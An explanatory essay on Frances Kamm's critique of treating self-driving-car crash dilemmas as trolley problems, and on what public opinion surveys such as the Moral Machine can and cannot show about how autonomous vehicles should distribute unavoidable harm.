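# Frances Kamm on Using Public Opinion Surveys to Decide How Self-Driving Cars Distribute Harm

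## Kamm's chapter and the trolley problem

In a few crashes, a self-driving car's software may determine who dies. Philosophers and engineers have debated how a car should distribute unavoidable harm. From about 2015, a team of psychologists and behavioural economists surveyed the public on this question, eventually reaching millions of people, and argued that programmers need to know the answers. In a 2020 book chapter, the philosopher Frances Kamm discussed the same dilemmas and the common practice of calling them trolley problems.

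Kamm is a nonconsequentialist. Consequentialists, such as utilitarians, hold that the right act is the one with the best outcome, while Kamm holds that how harm comes about and what rights people have can make an act wrong even when its outcome is best. Her chapter, "The Use and Abuse of the Trolley Problem", covers medical treatments as well as self-driving cars and appears in S. Matthew Liao's collection *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020, pages 79 to 108). Much of that volume grew out of a 2016 conference at New York University, according to Symons's review essay, *Social and Political Aspects of the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. The next chapter is by Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan, three of the researchers who ran the surveys. Kamm's *Rights and Their Limits* (2022) contains a chapter with the same title as hers in Liao's collection, and in that book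 she also considers what the trolley problem might imply for redistributive economic policy.

### The cases and the problem

Philippa Foot devised the first trolley case in 1967. The brakes of a trolley fail, and its driver can either continue into five people or steer onto a side track, where the trolley will kill one. Judith Jarvis Thomson later gave the choice to a bystander who has nothing to do with the danger but is standing next to a switch that would send the trolley onto the side track. In Thomson's footbridge case, there is no side track, and the only way to stop the trolley is to push a heavy man off a bridge into its path. In the fourth standard case, which has no trolley, a surgeon could kill one healthy patient and use his organs to save five dying patients.

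Each case is a choice between one death and five, yet most people think the driver may turn the trolley and the surgeon may not kill the patient. Thomson originally held that the bystander may also turn the trolley but may not push the man.

Kamm uses "the trolley problem" to mean the general question these verdicts raise, rather than any one of the stories. The question is why it is sometimes permissible, and sometimes not, to kill fewer people to save more. The philosopher Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, uses the term the same way and stresses that the question concerns both who does the killing and how. The problem therefore includes the surgeon's case as well as the driver's. It also includes some cases that Kamm (2013) added in *Who Turned the Trolley?*, the first of her Tanner Lectures at Berkeley, such as whether someone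 may divert a flood or an unmanned missile from a large city towards a country town. The same puzzle can arise when people would be seriously injured but nobody would die.

Thomson later used the name "trolley problem" more narrowly, for the contrast between the bystander's turning the trolley and his pushing the man. In 2008 she also changed her mind about the bystander. Suppose he could turn the trolley onto either himself or a stranger. She argued that he may not sacrifice the stranger to save the five when he could sacrifice himself instead, and that he may let the five die because morality does not require him to give up his own life. From there she concluded that he may not turn the trolley onto the stranger even when he cannot sacrifice himself. If so, turning and pushing are both wrong for a bystander, and Thomson's version of the problem disappears. Kamm replied that her own version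 would remain. The driver may turn the trolley, but in her judgement he may not press a button that topples the man from the bridge, and that difference would still need explaining.

### What the cases are for

Kamm defends the artificiality of these stories by comparing them to scientific experiments. Philosophers construct a case in which one theory implies that an act is permissible and a rival theory implies that it is not. They then use their considered judgement of the case to choose between the theories or revise them. Some critics recommend looking for a way to save everybody, which would be sensible in real life but would spoil the test.

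The surgeon's case tests consequentialism. If the right act is always the one that brings about the greater good, and the greater good is the survival of the greater number, the surgeon should kill. Anyone who judges that he may not kill has a reason to believe in what philosophers call a side constraint on harming people. For Kamm, a side constraint takes priority over the greater good rather than just being weighed against it, so people may pursue the greater good only in ways that respect the constraint. The driver's case creates a difficulty for those who, like Kamm, accept such a constraint, because it must forbid the surgeon to kill but still allow the driver to turn.

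One proposed explanation is the doctrine of double effect. It holds that intending a death is wrong even as a means to a greater good, but that causing a death one merely foresees may be acceptable. The surgeon intends his patient's death, while the driver only foresees the death he causes. Foot tested the doctrine with another medical case, in which a doctor could save five patients with a gas that would also kill one person who cannot be moved. Releasing the gas still seems wrong, even though the doctor does not intend that death.

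Foot's own explanation was that the driver will kill somebody whatever he does, and so should kill fewer, while the surgeon has a choice between killing one person and letting five die. Kamm finds this too permissive, because it would allow the driver to topple the man from the bridge, since he would otherwise kill five. It also seems too strict, because Thomson's bystander appears to be free to pull the switch, even though the alternative is only letting five die, as it is for the surgeon. Each new case keeps the numbers fixed and changes one feature of how the one person comes to die. In this respect, the comparison with an experiment is fair, and Lawlor (2022), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, also likens trolley cases to laboratory experiments. He makes the same kind of comparison with cars, asking how it can be true that a car in an apparently similar position should not swerve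 if the trolley should be diverted.

### Why a car dilemma is not simply a trolley problem

In one of their first papers on the subject, Bonnefon and his colleagues wrote that unavoidable crashes bear "a striking resemblance" to the trolley problem. Nyholm reports that Kamm disagrees, at least about many of the examples in circulation. Kamm thinks the trolley cases are carefully designed to bring out particular moral distinctions, and that many car dilemmas are not about those distinctions. These include the vignettes of the Moral Machine, the MIT website that asked visitors which of two groups a car should kill. Someone choosing between killing three grandfathers and killing four toddlers, the kind of choice Nyholm mentions, reveals something about how they weigh age and numbers. But the two options do not differ in whether the car kills people or lets them die, or in whether someone's death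 is the means of saving the others, so the choice cannot show whether those distinctions matter. Trolley cases also assume that nobody is to blame for being in danger, although in real traffic somebody often is.

Symons thinks this kind of clarification is the main contribution of Kamm's chapter. Moral philosophers used the scenarios for a different purpose from companies and engineers, who now use them to think about legal liability, risk and responsible design.

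The timing of the decision also differs. Kamm had thought about programming in advance long before self-driving cars were on the road. In *Morality, Mortality* (1996) she imagined a driverless ambulance that somebody must program either always to put speed first, even if it will hit pedestrians on the way to hospital, or never to do so. She asked whether anyone could justify the rule that puts speed first. Nyholm reports that Kamm nonetheless sees important differences between that case and the ethics of real self-driving cars.

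A programmer's choice differs from that of the bystander at the switch, who knows that five people will die if she does nothing and that one will die if she acts. The bystander chooses once, about people who are already in front of her, and she may be free not to intervene. Kamm suggests that the trolley's driver might have a duty to turn it where a bystander has only an option.

Suppose a programmer is writing a rule for a car that is heading towards five people and could turn into a side road where there is one. She writes it months beforehand, for every car that will run the software, without knowing who the five or the one will be, or how often the car's sensors will miscount them. If she writes no instruction to turn, the car will stay in its lane and brake as hard as it can, and that will also be her decision. Woollard argues in *The New Trolley Problem* that programmers have to set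 some response in any case, so requiring them to make the car act involves no more agency on their part than requiring them to make it do nothing.

It is also hard to say whether a car that continues into the five kills them or lets them die. Thomson thought it obvious that a human driver whose brakes fail, and who takes his hands off the wheel, cannot claim that he merely let the people in front of him die. A driverless car has no driver, and Woollard argues that our present concepts may not settle whose act the car's movement is, and that society may need new conventions to decide it. In her view, even a complete solution to the human cases would not transfer directly to cars. She does hold that the constraint on doing harm has some application to machines. For example, if a driverless car is taking a dying passenger to hospital down a narrow road and a pedestrian is stuck in front of it,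 the car ought to stop.

I would not make too much of the timing by itself, however.

Deciding in advance probably makes less moral difference by itself than it seems to. A hospital with a standing rule to kill healthy patients for their organs would wrong them at least as much as a surgeon who decided to do it on the day. The programmer differs from the bystander mainly in that she is uncertain about outcomes and has no neutral option.

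### The case for comparing them anyway

Keeling's *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (2019) answers several objections to the comparison, including the complaint that such crashes will never happen. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich had argued that a car moving slowly enough to make a meaningful choice is unlikely to face such a dilemma, and that a car moving too fast to avoid one will not have enough control to choose. Keeling accepts this for the sake of argument but denies that it matters. He draws an analogy with the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume, quantity and temperature of a gas whose particles take up no space and lose no energy when they collide. No such gas exists, but the law accurately describes a broad class of real gases. Similarly, a philosopher can use an idealised case to find out how one property of an act affects whether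 it is permissible, and can reasonably hope that the property matters in messier cases too. The analogy is limited because physicists can find out where the law fails by measuring real gases, and there is no comparable way to test a moral idealisation.

Keeling also offers a case closer to real driving. A motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. A self-driving car can either brake, in which case the crowd will die, or accelerate into the motorcyclist, killing him but deflecting the skid. Keeling thinks it would be too demanding to require the car to intervene, which suggests that minimising harm is not all that matters. Woollard agrees with that conclusion but doubts his reason, because we protect human agents from excessive demands on the grounds that their bodies and lives are their own, and that reason doesn't apply to an empty car. Their disagreement shows the value of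 the method, because it depends on one identifiable feature of the case.

Risk is a more serious difficulty. In a trolley case everyone knows what will happen, and in 2016 Nyholm and his co-author Jilles Smids argued that reasoning about risks is different in kind from reasoning about known outcomes. Keeling replies with the standard model of decision under risk. For each action, one takes every way the world might turn out, multiplies the probability the car assigns to it by the moral value of the result, and adds up the products:

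Σ cr(ωᵢ) × u(xᵢ)

Here cr(ωᵢ) is the probability the car assigns to the world being in state ωᵢ, and u(xᵢ) is the value of the outcome in that state. The car should take the action with the highest sum. Keeling says trolley cases are relevant to u, though not to the probabilities, because someone has to decide which features of an outcome count before the sum means anything.

At the programmer's junction, for example, suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that the five people will fail to get clear and all die, while turning would certainly kill the one. Staying in lane would then cause 1.5 expected deaths and turning would cause 1, so a harm-minimising car would turn. But if it is twice as bad to kill someone by steering into them, then with the same probabilities turning counts as 2 deaths, and the car should stay in its lane.

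Kamm's side constraint fits this model awkwardly, though, because it is supposed to take priority over the greater good rather than count as one more weight in the total. A programmer could instead rule out certain actions before calculating the total. She would then have to decide how likely a death must be before an action is ruled out, because almost any movement of a car has some small chance of killing someone. The standard trolley cases don't help her set that threshold, because their outcomes are certain.

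Keeling accepts that a car may not know how many people are in its path, and that engineers often rely on neural networks that do not follow explicit moral rules. He does not expect anyone to program trolley verdicts into a car, but thinks philosophers should work out what makes an act right and bring that to the people designing the system. One of his examples is Kamm's Principle of Permissible Harm, which roughly allows a killing when the event that kills one person is itself the saving of the others, and forbids it when the death is merely a causal means to saving them. The principle permits turning the trolley but not pushing the man off the bridge.

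Nyholm views the comparison with trolley cases more favourably than his earlier work with Smids might suggest. He still thinks real crashes differ from trolley cases in their uncertainty and in the legal and moral responsibility involved. But listing those differences starts to identify what matters in a real crash, so the comparison is at least indirectly useful even where the analogy fails. He recommends it as one method among several. This defence is modest, since almost any comparison would be useful by that standard, and it is compatible with Kamm's complaint about loosely built examples. Keeling's defence is stronger, but it depends on cases built as carefully as Kamm asks, and on some way to tell which verdicts about them to trust.

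## What the surveys asked and what people answered

In *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016) reported six online surveys they ran between June and November 2015. They recruited 1,928 US residents through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money, and paid each 25 cents. Most of the scenarios involved a car about to hit pedestrians that could avoid them only by swerving and killing its own passenger. A harm-minimising car, which the researchers call "utilitarian", would cause the fewest deaths even if its passengers died. A passenger-protecting car would save its passengers even if more people outside it died. Participants approved of harm-minimising cars and wanted other people to buy them, but would prefer to ride in passenger-protecting ones themselves.

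### Approving of a car and buying it

In the first study, 182 people considered a car that could kill either one passenger or ten pedestrians, and 76 per cent thought it more moral to sacrifice the passenger. They also rated the most moral way to program cars on a scale from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise casualties), and the median rating was 85. Fewer, 67 per cent, expected real cars to work that way. In the second study, with 451 people, the researchers varied the number of pedestrians from 1 to 100. Only 23 per cent approved of sacrificing the passenger for a single pedestrian, which would not reduce the number of deaths, but approval rose with the number of people saved until it matched the level in the first study.

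The 259 people in the third study imagined themselves in the car, either alone or with a co-worker or relative. Having a relative in the car lowered their approval of the sacrifice, though the average stayed above the midpoint of the scale. But when people imagined dying in a harm-minimising car with a relative, their median likelihood of buying one was 19 on a 100-point scale, and the median for a passenger-protecting car was still only 50.

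In the fourth study, 267 people divided 100 points among several algorithms three times, according to how moral the algorithms were, how comfortable they would be with other people's cars using them, and how likely they would be to buy a car that used them. An algorithm that killed the passenger to save ten pedestrians received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for other people's cars, but 33 for buying. One that swerved into a single pedestrian to save ten people scored well on all three, so participants had little objection to buying a car that would kill one person to save ten if the person killed was someone else.

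The last two studies were about the law. The 376 people in the fifth thought it moral to sacrifice the person in the car to save pedestrians, with a median rating of 70, and it made little difference whether a human driver or an algorithm did it. They were more willing to have the law enforce this for algorithms than for human drivers, but average support was below 50 out of 100 in every version. Support was highest for an algorithm that saved ten lives, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 33 to 46. In the sixth study, 393 people gave a median likelihood of 59 for buying a self-driving car without such a law and 21 for buying one with it.

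That drop is hard to interpret, because people may have disliked the prospect of dying for strangers, the government deciding the matter, or both. Bonnefon and colleagues feared that a law could cause more deaths by delaying the adoption of safer cars, but they also warned that opinion on such a new issue might change.

Later experiments support the finding about self-interest. In *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, participants judged crashes as a passenger, a pedestrian or an observer, and what they wanted the car to do depended strongly on their role. They tended to protect themselves even when the other option would clearly have saved more people.

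It is less certain whether this affects what people buy. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Hands Off the Wheel, Hands Off the Choice*, ran a choice experiment with 1,032 Koreans. The cars differed in price, annual accident probability, who was responsible for an accident, personalisation of the algorithm, and whether the car protected its driver or a pedestrian. Whom the car protected had no significant effect on choices overall. Participants cared much more about a low accident probability, and preferred manufacturers or software developers rather than drivers to be responsible for accidents.

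This was not a replication, since the 2016 participants had considered one passenger against many pedestrians. An average effect near zero can also hide opposing preferences. Men, city dwellers and people on lower incomes were more likely to favour cars that protect the driver. But the Korean design is closer to how people buy cars. Someone who has just read about dying in a particular car will probably give that more weight than a buyer who is also comparing prices and safety records.

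### The Moral Machine

In June 2016 the same researchers, now part of a larger team, put the Moral Machine online. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, analysed 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Visitors saw a car with failed brakes and two possible outcomes, one if it stayed on course and one if it swerved. Each outcome killed one group of up to five characters and spared another, and visitors clicked on the outcome they preferred. Each session had 13 scenarios.

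The scenarios varied nine attributes. Six were the characters' species (human or pet), number, age, sex, fitness and social status. The other three were whether the characters were passengers or pedestrians, whether the pedestrians were crossing legally, and whether the car had to swerve to spare the characters.

In one scenario, a man, a woman and a boy are in the car. Two elderly men and an elderly woman are crossing in front of it against a "do not cross" signal. If the car stays on course, it will kill the three pedestrians, and if it swerves, it will hit a barrier and kill the three passengers. The two groups have the same number of males and females, but they differ in age, in whether they are inside the car and in whether they are breaking the law. Saving the pedestrians would also require the car to swerve.

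A visitor who chooses to keep the car on course may want to save the boy, think that people who cross illegally should bear the risk, believe that a car should protect its passengers, or dislike making the car swerve. She may also have no view and click at random. Her answer shows which outcome she picked, but not why, how strongly she preferred it, or whether she would consider the other outcome wrong.

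Awad and colleagues could not recover any one person's reasons, but they could estimate how much each attribute mattered on average, because the site varied the attributes at random. They used conjoint analysis, a method for working out how much each feature of an option contributes to people's choices. For age, the calculation is:

ΔPr = Pr(visitors spare the group, if it is younger) − Pr(visitors spare the group, if it is older)

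Both probabilities are averages over everything else that varied in the scenarios. The result for age was 0.49. In the age scenarios, a younger group always faced an older one and exactly one group survived, so visitors spared the younger group about three times in four. The figure would be about the same if half of the visitors always saved the younger group and the other half ignored age, so it does not show that three quarters of visitors favour the young.

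The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Visitors also tended to spare people who were crossing legally, women over men, fit people over large people, and executives over homeless people. The preference for keeping the car on course was only 0.06, which means visitors chose it about 53 times in 100. The preference for pedestrians over passengers was also weak. Among individual characters, visitors were most likely to spare the baby, the girl, the boy and the pregnant woman. They spared the criminal less often than the dog but more often than the cat.

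Almost 493,000 visitors also answered questions about themselves. Their sex, age, income, education, politics and religion affected the strength of some preferences but reversed none of them. Both men and women tended to spare women, for example, and women did so more strongly.

Differences between countries were larger. Awad and colleagues grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents by how similar their answers were, and found three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some territories with French influence. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. People in the Southern cluster also had a stronger preference for sparing women and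 a weaker one for sparing humans over pets. Respondents in countries with more economic inequality tended to have a stronger preference for sparing people of high status.

People chose to visit the site, so even a large sample may not be representative. About 70 per cent were men, and most visitors had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. The team reweighted the American answers to match the census by age, sex, income and education, and the results barely changed, except for the preference for pedestrians. But reweighting assumes, for example, that young women who visit a website about self-driving cars think like young women who don't, and the team acknowledged that this is a strong assumption.

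The scenarios also left out uncertainty. Every character on the site was certain to die or survive, and there was no doubt about who was a child or who was a doctor. Visitors never had to weigh one risk against another, as a programmer must. They also had to pick one of the two outcomes, and could not answer that age or sex should make no difference.

### Letting people choose equal treatment

Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested how much this last restriction mattered. They surveyed 2,352 people in the United States and Britain, asking about one attribute at a time. For example, one randomly chosen group had to say whether cars should kill men to save women or kill women to save men. A second group could also answer that cars should treat men and women equally. In the first group, 87.7 per cent chose to save women, while 97.9 per cent of the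 second group chose equal treatment.

The wording of the third answer favoured it, because it was the only one that did not mention killing. In a second study, with 843 Americans, Bigman and Gray therefore reworded it to say that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Most people still wanted cars to ignore sex (92.6 per cent), fitness (88.8 per cent) and social status (84.7 per cent), but 53.1 per cent preferred to spare people who obeyed the law over people who crossed the road illegally. In a third study, almost 90 per cent of 993 people chose a car that considered only features of the situation, such as the number of people at risk, over one that also considered age, sex and status.

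In their reply, Awad and colleagues accepted that visitors to the Moral Machine could not ask for equality directly, but pointed out that the rewording had lowered support for equal treatment by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. A different description, such as "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people", might have lowered it further.

They also had unpublished answers from 585,531 visitors who had used sliders after a session to say how much each attribute should matter. The midpoint, which meant no preference, was the most common answer for sex, fitness, swerving, and passengers versus pedestrians, but not for species, number, age or legal crossing. Social status was the only attribute on which the slider answers clearly contradicted the earlier choices. Visitors had tended to save people of higher status, but when asked directly, they usually wanted cars to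 treat people of higher and lower status equally. The site had set the sliders in advance to roughly match each visitor's choices, which may have influenced the answers, but the pattern was similar among people who had moved the slider in question.

The two teams therefore agree about more than their exchange suggests. Neither set of direct answers gives much reason to think that people want cars to discriminate by sex, fitness or social status, even though the forced choices showed a preference on all three. The teams disagree mainly about age, and Germany's ethics commission on automated driving had already rejected distinctions based on age in 2017.

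A newer survey makes the case for equal treatment by age look weaker. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that "equal treatment" does not specify what a car should do. If a woman is in front of the car and a man is in the path of the swerve, a programmer can ignore their sex by choosing at random, by alternating between the two in successive crashes, or by always keeping the car on course. Only the first gives this woman and man equal chances. They gave 102 people dilemmas about sex, status and age, and offered each of these rules as the third answer.

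Participants chose the impartial rule 90 per cent of the time for sex and 74 per cent for status, but only 41 per cent for age. In Bigman and Gray's two studies, the figures for age were 77 and 61 per cent. Staying on course was the most popular of the three rules. The sample is small, and the authors caution that the studies are hard to compare because their wording differs. Still, support for ignoring age fell when people had to choose an actual rule, but support for ignoring sex stayed high.

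Even the preference for saving more people seems to depend on what other options a survey offers. In Bigman and Gray's first study, whether to save more people or fewer was the only question on which equal treatment was not the most common answer. But *Equal Chances or Fewer Victims* (Matros, Bilen and Matros, 2026) found robust support, across three experiments, for giving passengers and pedestrians a 50:50 chance of survival in crashes that set one life against many. With one passenger and ten pedestrians, that rule would cause an average of 5.5 deaths per crash, compared with 1 for a harm-minimising car. The Moral Machine did not offer a lottery, so its results do not show how many visitors would have wanted one. Visitors also could not ask for a human to decide, which participants in both experiments in *Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving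 Dilemmas* (Dong, You and Li, 2025) preferred to leaving the decision to AI.

Mentioning the programmers may also change the answers. The Moral Machine asked what the car should do, while Bigman and Gray asked how people should program it. In *The Alignment Target Problem*, Chen and Xie (2026) compared similar questions by surveying 1,002 American adults about a runaway mine train that would kill four miners unless somebody diverted it towards one. About 71 per cent thought a repairman could permissibly divert the train, and the same percentage thought a repair robot could. The figure was 62 per cent when the description added that the company's engineers had programmed the robot, and 63 per cent when the question was whether the engineers could permissibly program it to divert the train.

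These differences are modest and of borderline statistical significance, and the case does not involve a car. If they also hold for cars, surveys that ask only what the car should do will somewhat overstate support for programming it to sacrifice one person to save several.

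## Case judgements and opinion polls

Even if a survey avoided all these problems and accurately showed what the public thinks a car should do, Kamm would not accept this as proof that the car should do it. Her reasons come from a method she developed before anyone polled the public about self-driving cars.

### How Kamm uses cases

In *Intricate Ethics* (2007), Kamm advises readers to consider as many of their own judgements about cases as they need. She advises them not to dismiss a judgement as a mistake just because it conflicts with a simple and plausible principle, but to assume that some other principle, possibly a surprising one, can account for all their judgements. In *Off Her Trolley?*, a critical article on the book, Norcross (2008) quotes her instruction to "consider your case-based judgments, rather than a survey of everyone's judgments". Kamm thinks one person who analyses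 and tries to justify her own judgements will achieve more than a survey would.

In an interview that Voorhoeve published in *Frances Kamm* (2009), Kamm said that she has no considered judgement about a case until she has pictured it in detail, with an open mind. After reaching a judgement, she asks which feature of the case led her to it.

In one of Kamm's examples, a doctor and a janitor will both die without a transplant, and there is only one organ. The doctor, if saved, would save five other people. Kamm judged that this should not give the doctor priority, and her judgement seemed to support the principle that we must not treat people merely as means.

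She then imagined having several organs to distribute. The first could save either A or B, who are both nearby. The others could save five people on the far side of a river, which she is too weak to cross. After a transplant, B could take the organs across, but A could not. Kamm judged that B may have priority, even though this means refusing A an organ because A would be less useful. The simple principle therefore could not explain both of her judgements. She instead proposed that usefulness may count when it helps to distribute the resource in question. B would carry organs to people who need them, whereas the doctor's patients need the doctor rather than an organ.

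Voorhoeve suggested that Kamm's verdict about the doctor might instead come from habit. In ordinary life we rarely know what patients will do after treatment, so we learn to ignore it. Kamm replied that she could imagine knowing for certain that the doctor would go straight from his treatment to operate on the five, and that she still saw a difference. Her verdict could still come from habit, since a habitual judgement might feel just as convincing. But because Kamm had explained her verdict, Voorhoeve could propose a rival explanation and she could try to answer it.

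Kamm looks for a principle that fits our case judgements, and also asks why that principle should matter. Her Principle of Permissible Harm distinguishes between ways of causing a death, even though the victim dies either way. She defends such distinctions by appealing to the status of persons. If we were allowed to kill one person in a certain way to save five, everyone, including the five, would be the kind of being that others may use in that way. She admitted to Voorhoeve that she could not yet spell out the conception of a person behind this idea. She also accepted that we might abandon our case judgements once we saw what underlay them.

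This is why agreement alone does not satisfy Kamm. The psychologist Marc Hauser once told her research seminar that people in different cultures give the same verdicts about turning the trolley and pushing the man. One of his colleagues asked what more she needed. Kamm worried that everyone could be wrong. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had found that people make systematic mistakes about probability, and these are still mistakes even though they are common. Moral errors are harder to identify, though, because nobody can check a moral verdict against a mathematical proof.

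### Four things a poll may record

A poll may record what people would prefer to happen, what they predict they would do, what they judge to be morally right, or what they judge to be right and why. These answers can differ even for the same crash.

In the first study in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, 76 per cent of participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. This is a moral verdict rather than a preference, because someone can think a sacrifice is moral and still hope that the car will not make it, especially if she is the passenger. It is also not a prediction about what she would buy, and later studies in the same paper gave good reason not to treat it as one.

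The 76 per cent figure is incomplete even as a verdict, because "more moral" is a comparison. One participant may think the car must sacrifice the passenger. Another may think the sacrifice would be admirable but that protecting the passenger would also be permissible. Both would answer that the sacrifice is more moral, but they disagree about whether a manufacturer may sell passenger-protecting cars. The trolley problem is about what is permissible, and the figure doesn't show how many participants thought protecting the passenger was impermissible.

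The figure also doesn't show why participants answered as they did. Some may simply have counted the deaths, while others may have thought that people who choose to travel by car should bear the danger it creates. Those two groups would probably disagree about a car with ten passengers and one pedestrian in front of it. A researcher could also ask them about that case and have them explain any difference between their answers. Doing this with each participant would be close to what Kamm does alone, but it would be hard to repeat with millions of people.

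Preferences and predictions are still useful. A manufacturer estimating its sales, for example, needs to know what people will buy, and their moral judgements would be a poor guide to that.

### The opt-out argument

The survey researchers have an argument for polling that does not require the public to be right about ethics. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, in *The Moral Psychology of AI and the Ethical Opt-Out Problem*, accept that training allows ethicists to think more deeply about these questions, and that the intuitions of laypeople are often uninformed. They still think it would be a grave mistake to ignore laypeople. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

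1. Self-driving cars could save many lives if enough people used them.
2. People are free not to use them.
3. Many people will refuse to use them if they strongly dislike the rules the cars follow in a crash.
4. Even the morally best rule could therefore cost more lives through refusals than it saves in crashes.
5. So whoever sets the rules needs to know what people find acceptable, whether the aim is to accommodate the public or to change its mind.

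The last step makes the argument difficult to dismiss, because a government would need to know what people think whether it wanted to educate them or accommodate them. Bonnefon and his co-authors take no position on which it should do.

The fourth step could hold even if few people refused. Suppose that a country has 1,000 road deaths a year, that passenger-protecting cars would prevent 800 of them if everyone used one, and that harm-minimising cars would prevent 810. If the benefit is proportional to the number of users, then:

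lives saved = share of people using the cars × lives saved if everyone used them

In an invented example, passenger-protecting cars would save 400 lives a year if half the population used them. Harm-minimising cars would save 405 if they were equally popular, but only 324 if their share fell to 40 per cent. They would lose their advantage below a share of about 49.4 per cent. More generally, if crashes that force a choice between lives are rare, the number of people using the cars will usually matter more than the rule the cars follow.

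Bonnefon and colleagues also answer people who doubt that such crashes will happen. They argue that every manoeuvre slightly changes the risks to passengers, pedestrians and other drivers, and that the effects will show up in statistics from thousands of cars. For example, one model of car might kill one passenger for every two pedestrians, and another might kill one passenger for every seven. Regulators faced a similar trade-off with bull bars, the metal guards on the front of some vehicles, which many of them banned because they disproportionately harmed pedestrians and people in other vehicles.

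The third step has the least support. It depends mainly on the 2016 studies, in which people predicted what they would buy before they could have owned such a car. The Korean choice experiment adds little. In another experiment described in the chapter, about half of 369 Americans read three crash dilemmas before answering questions about self-driving cars, and the others answered the questions first. Among the 264 who had never heard of the dilemmas, reading them made no detectable difference to how safe they expected the cars to be or how likely they were to choose one. This is some evidence that surveys like these don't frighten people. But it does not test the third step, because nobody told the participants that the cars would resolve the dilemmas in a way they disliked.

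Driverless taxis provide some evidence about what people actually do. Waymo has sold driverless rides to the public since 2020, and its passengers now take hundreds of thousands of trips a week. They do not choose a crash rule when they book, and most probably do not know what the car would do if it could not protect both them and a pedestrian. Many people are evidently willing to use self-driving cars before anyone has settled the ethics of crashes.

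But hiring a ride is a smaller commitment than buying a car. A taxi passenger accepts the risk for one trip and can travel some other way tomorrow, while a buyer spends a lot of money and may use the car to drive her children around for years. The number of rides also leaves out the people who stay away. Most importantly, the surveys predicted that people would refuse cars they *knew* would sacrifice them, and taxi passengers have not faced that choice. The popularity of the taxis is evidence against a general refusal to ride in self-driving cars, but people might still refuse a car advertised as following a harm-minimising rule.

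### Taking account of public opinion

If the opt-out argument works, policymakers must take account of public opinion, but that opinion could still be wrong. Suppose buyers would accept self-driving cars only if the cars spared executives rather than homeless people. A government might then have to weigh the lives the cars would save against the injustice of the rule. The rule would be just as unjust to a homeless pedestrian however many buyers insisted on it. Someone who accepts side constraints could hold that the government may not allow such a rule even to save more lives.

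In another chapter of Liao's collection, Shannon Vallor and Wendell Wallach make the general point that observing people may reveal their preferences but "will not indicate what is right, good, just, or appropriate". Symons quotes this passage, and he also complains that many contributors to the collection deny that moral philosophy is directly useful in developing AI, giving the opt-out argument as an example. That example is a little unfair to Bonnefon and colleagues, who allow that ethicists could find the right rule and persuade the public to accept it. But whether to persuade people or give them what they want is itself a moral question, which a survey of their preferences cannot settle.

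In one of its 2017 rules, Germany's ethics commission rejected distinctions based on age, sex or any other personal feature in unavoidable crashes. Under the same rule, programming cars to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. Another rule gives human life priority over the lives of animals.

Awad and colleagues compared these rules with the Moral Machine results. Visitors to the site agreed with the commission about animals, and their preference for saving more people fitted a policy the commission had left open. They disagreed with it about age, tending to favour the young. Awad and colleagues warned that policymakers who give children no special status will have to explain why, and should expect a backlash the first time a self-driving car sacrifices a child. They did not conclude that the commission should change its rule.

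That is a reasonable way to use a survey. The commission reported a year before the Moral Machine results appeared, so it did not knowingly overrule the public, and later surveys suggest that opinion about age depends heavily on the wording of the question. According to *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, the commission's report influenced Germany's 2021 act on autonomous driving, which the country hopes will become an international model. Paulo and Möck, in *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences*, also see a place for public preferences in regulation and reject some criticisms of the Moral Machine.

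### Objections to relying on one's own judgement

Kamm's alternative to polling also has problems. Norcross, a consequentialist, objects that hardly anyone shares some of the judgements her arguments depend on. He asked students, colleagues, friends and relatives about them, and for several important cases found nobody who agreed with her, even among other nonconsequentialists.

If thoughtful people who share Kamm's general outlook consider a case and none of them reaches her verdict, she has some reason to suspect that she has missed something, or that her theory is influencing how she sees the case. She could correctly reply that disagreement does not make a judgement wrong, just as agreement does not make it correct, but she would still have that reason for doubt.

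Norcross also argues that surveys can show that our judgements are unreliable, using an example from the philosopher Peter Unger. A trolley is heading towards six people. A bystander can do nothing, turn it onto a track where it will kill three, or stop it with a second trolley, killing the two people on board. She could instead use a remote control to send a large man on motorised roller skates into the first trolley's path, killing only him.

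Norcross put this case to half of the students in each of several classes, and 75 to 85 per cent of them said sending the man was at least permissible. He offered the other half only two options, doing nothing or sending the man. In all but one class, 65 to 75 per cent of this half said the bystander must do nothing. Yet every student said the two extra options should make no moral difference.

The order of the cases also affected students' answers. When Norcross described the trolley case before the surgeon's case, more than 95 per cent of students thought it permissible to turn the trolley. When he described the surgeon's case first, a much smaller majority thought so.

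These results are a problem for anyone who relies on first reactions, including the designers of opinion polls. They are less obviously a problem for Kamm, who considers the same cases repeatedly and could notice that an extra option had changed her mind. But reflection may not remove the effect, and someone who has spent years developing a theory may find it particularly hard to look at a case afresh.

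Norcross thinks it is permissible to send the man in both versions, whatever his students say. He uses their answers only to show that a confident judgement can depend on something irrelevant. Kamm has no obvious reason to object to this use of surveys. Her own example of mistakes about probability came from psychologists who studied how people make decisions, and similar research might reveal mistakes in moral judgement.

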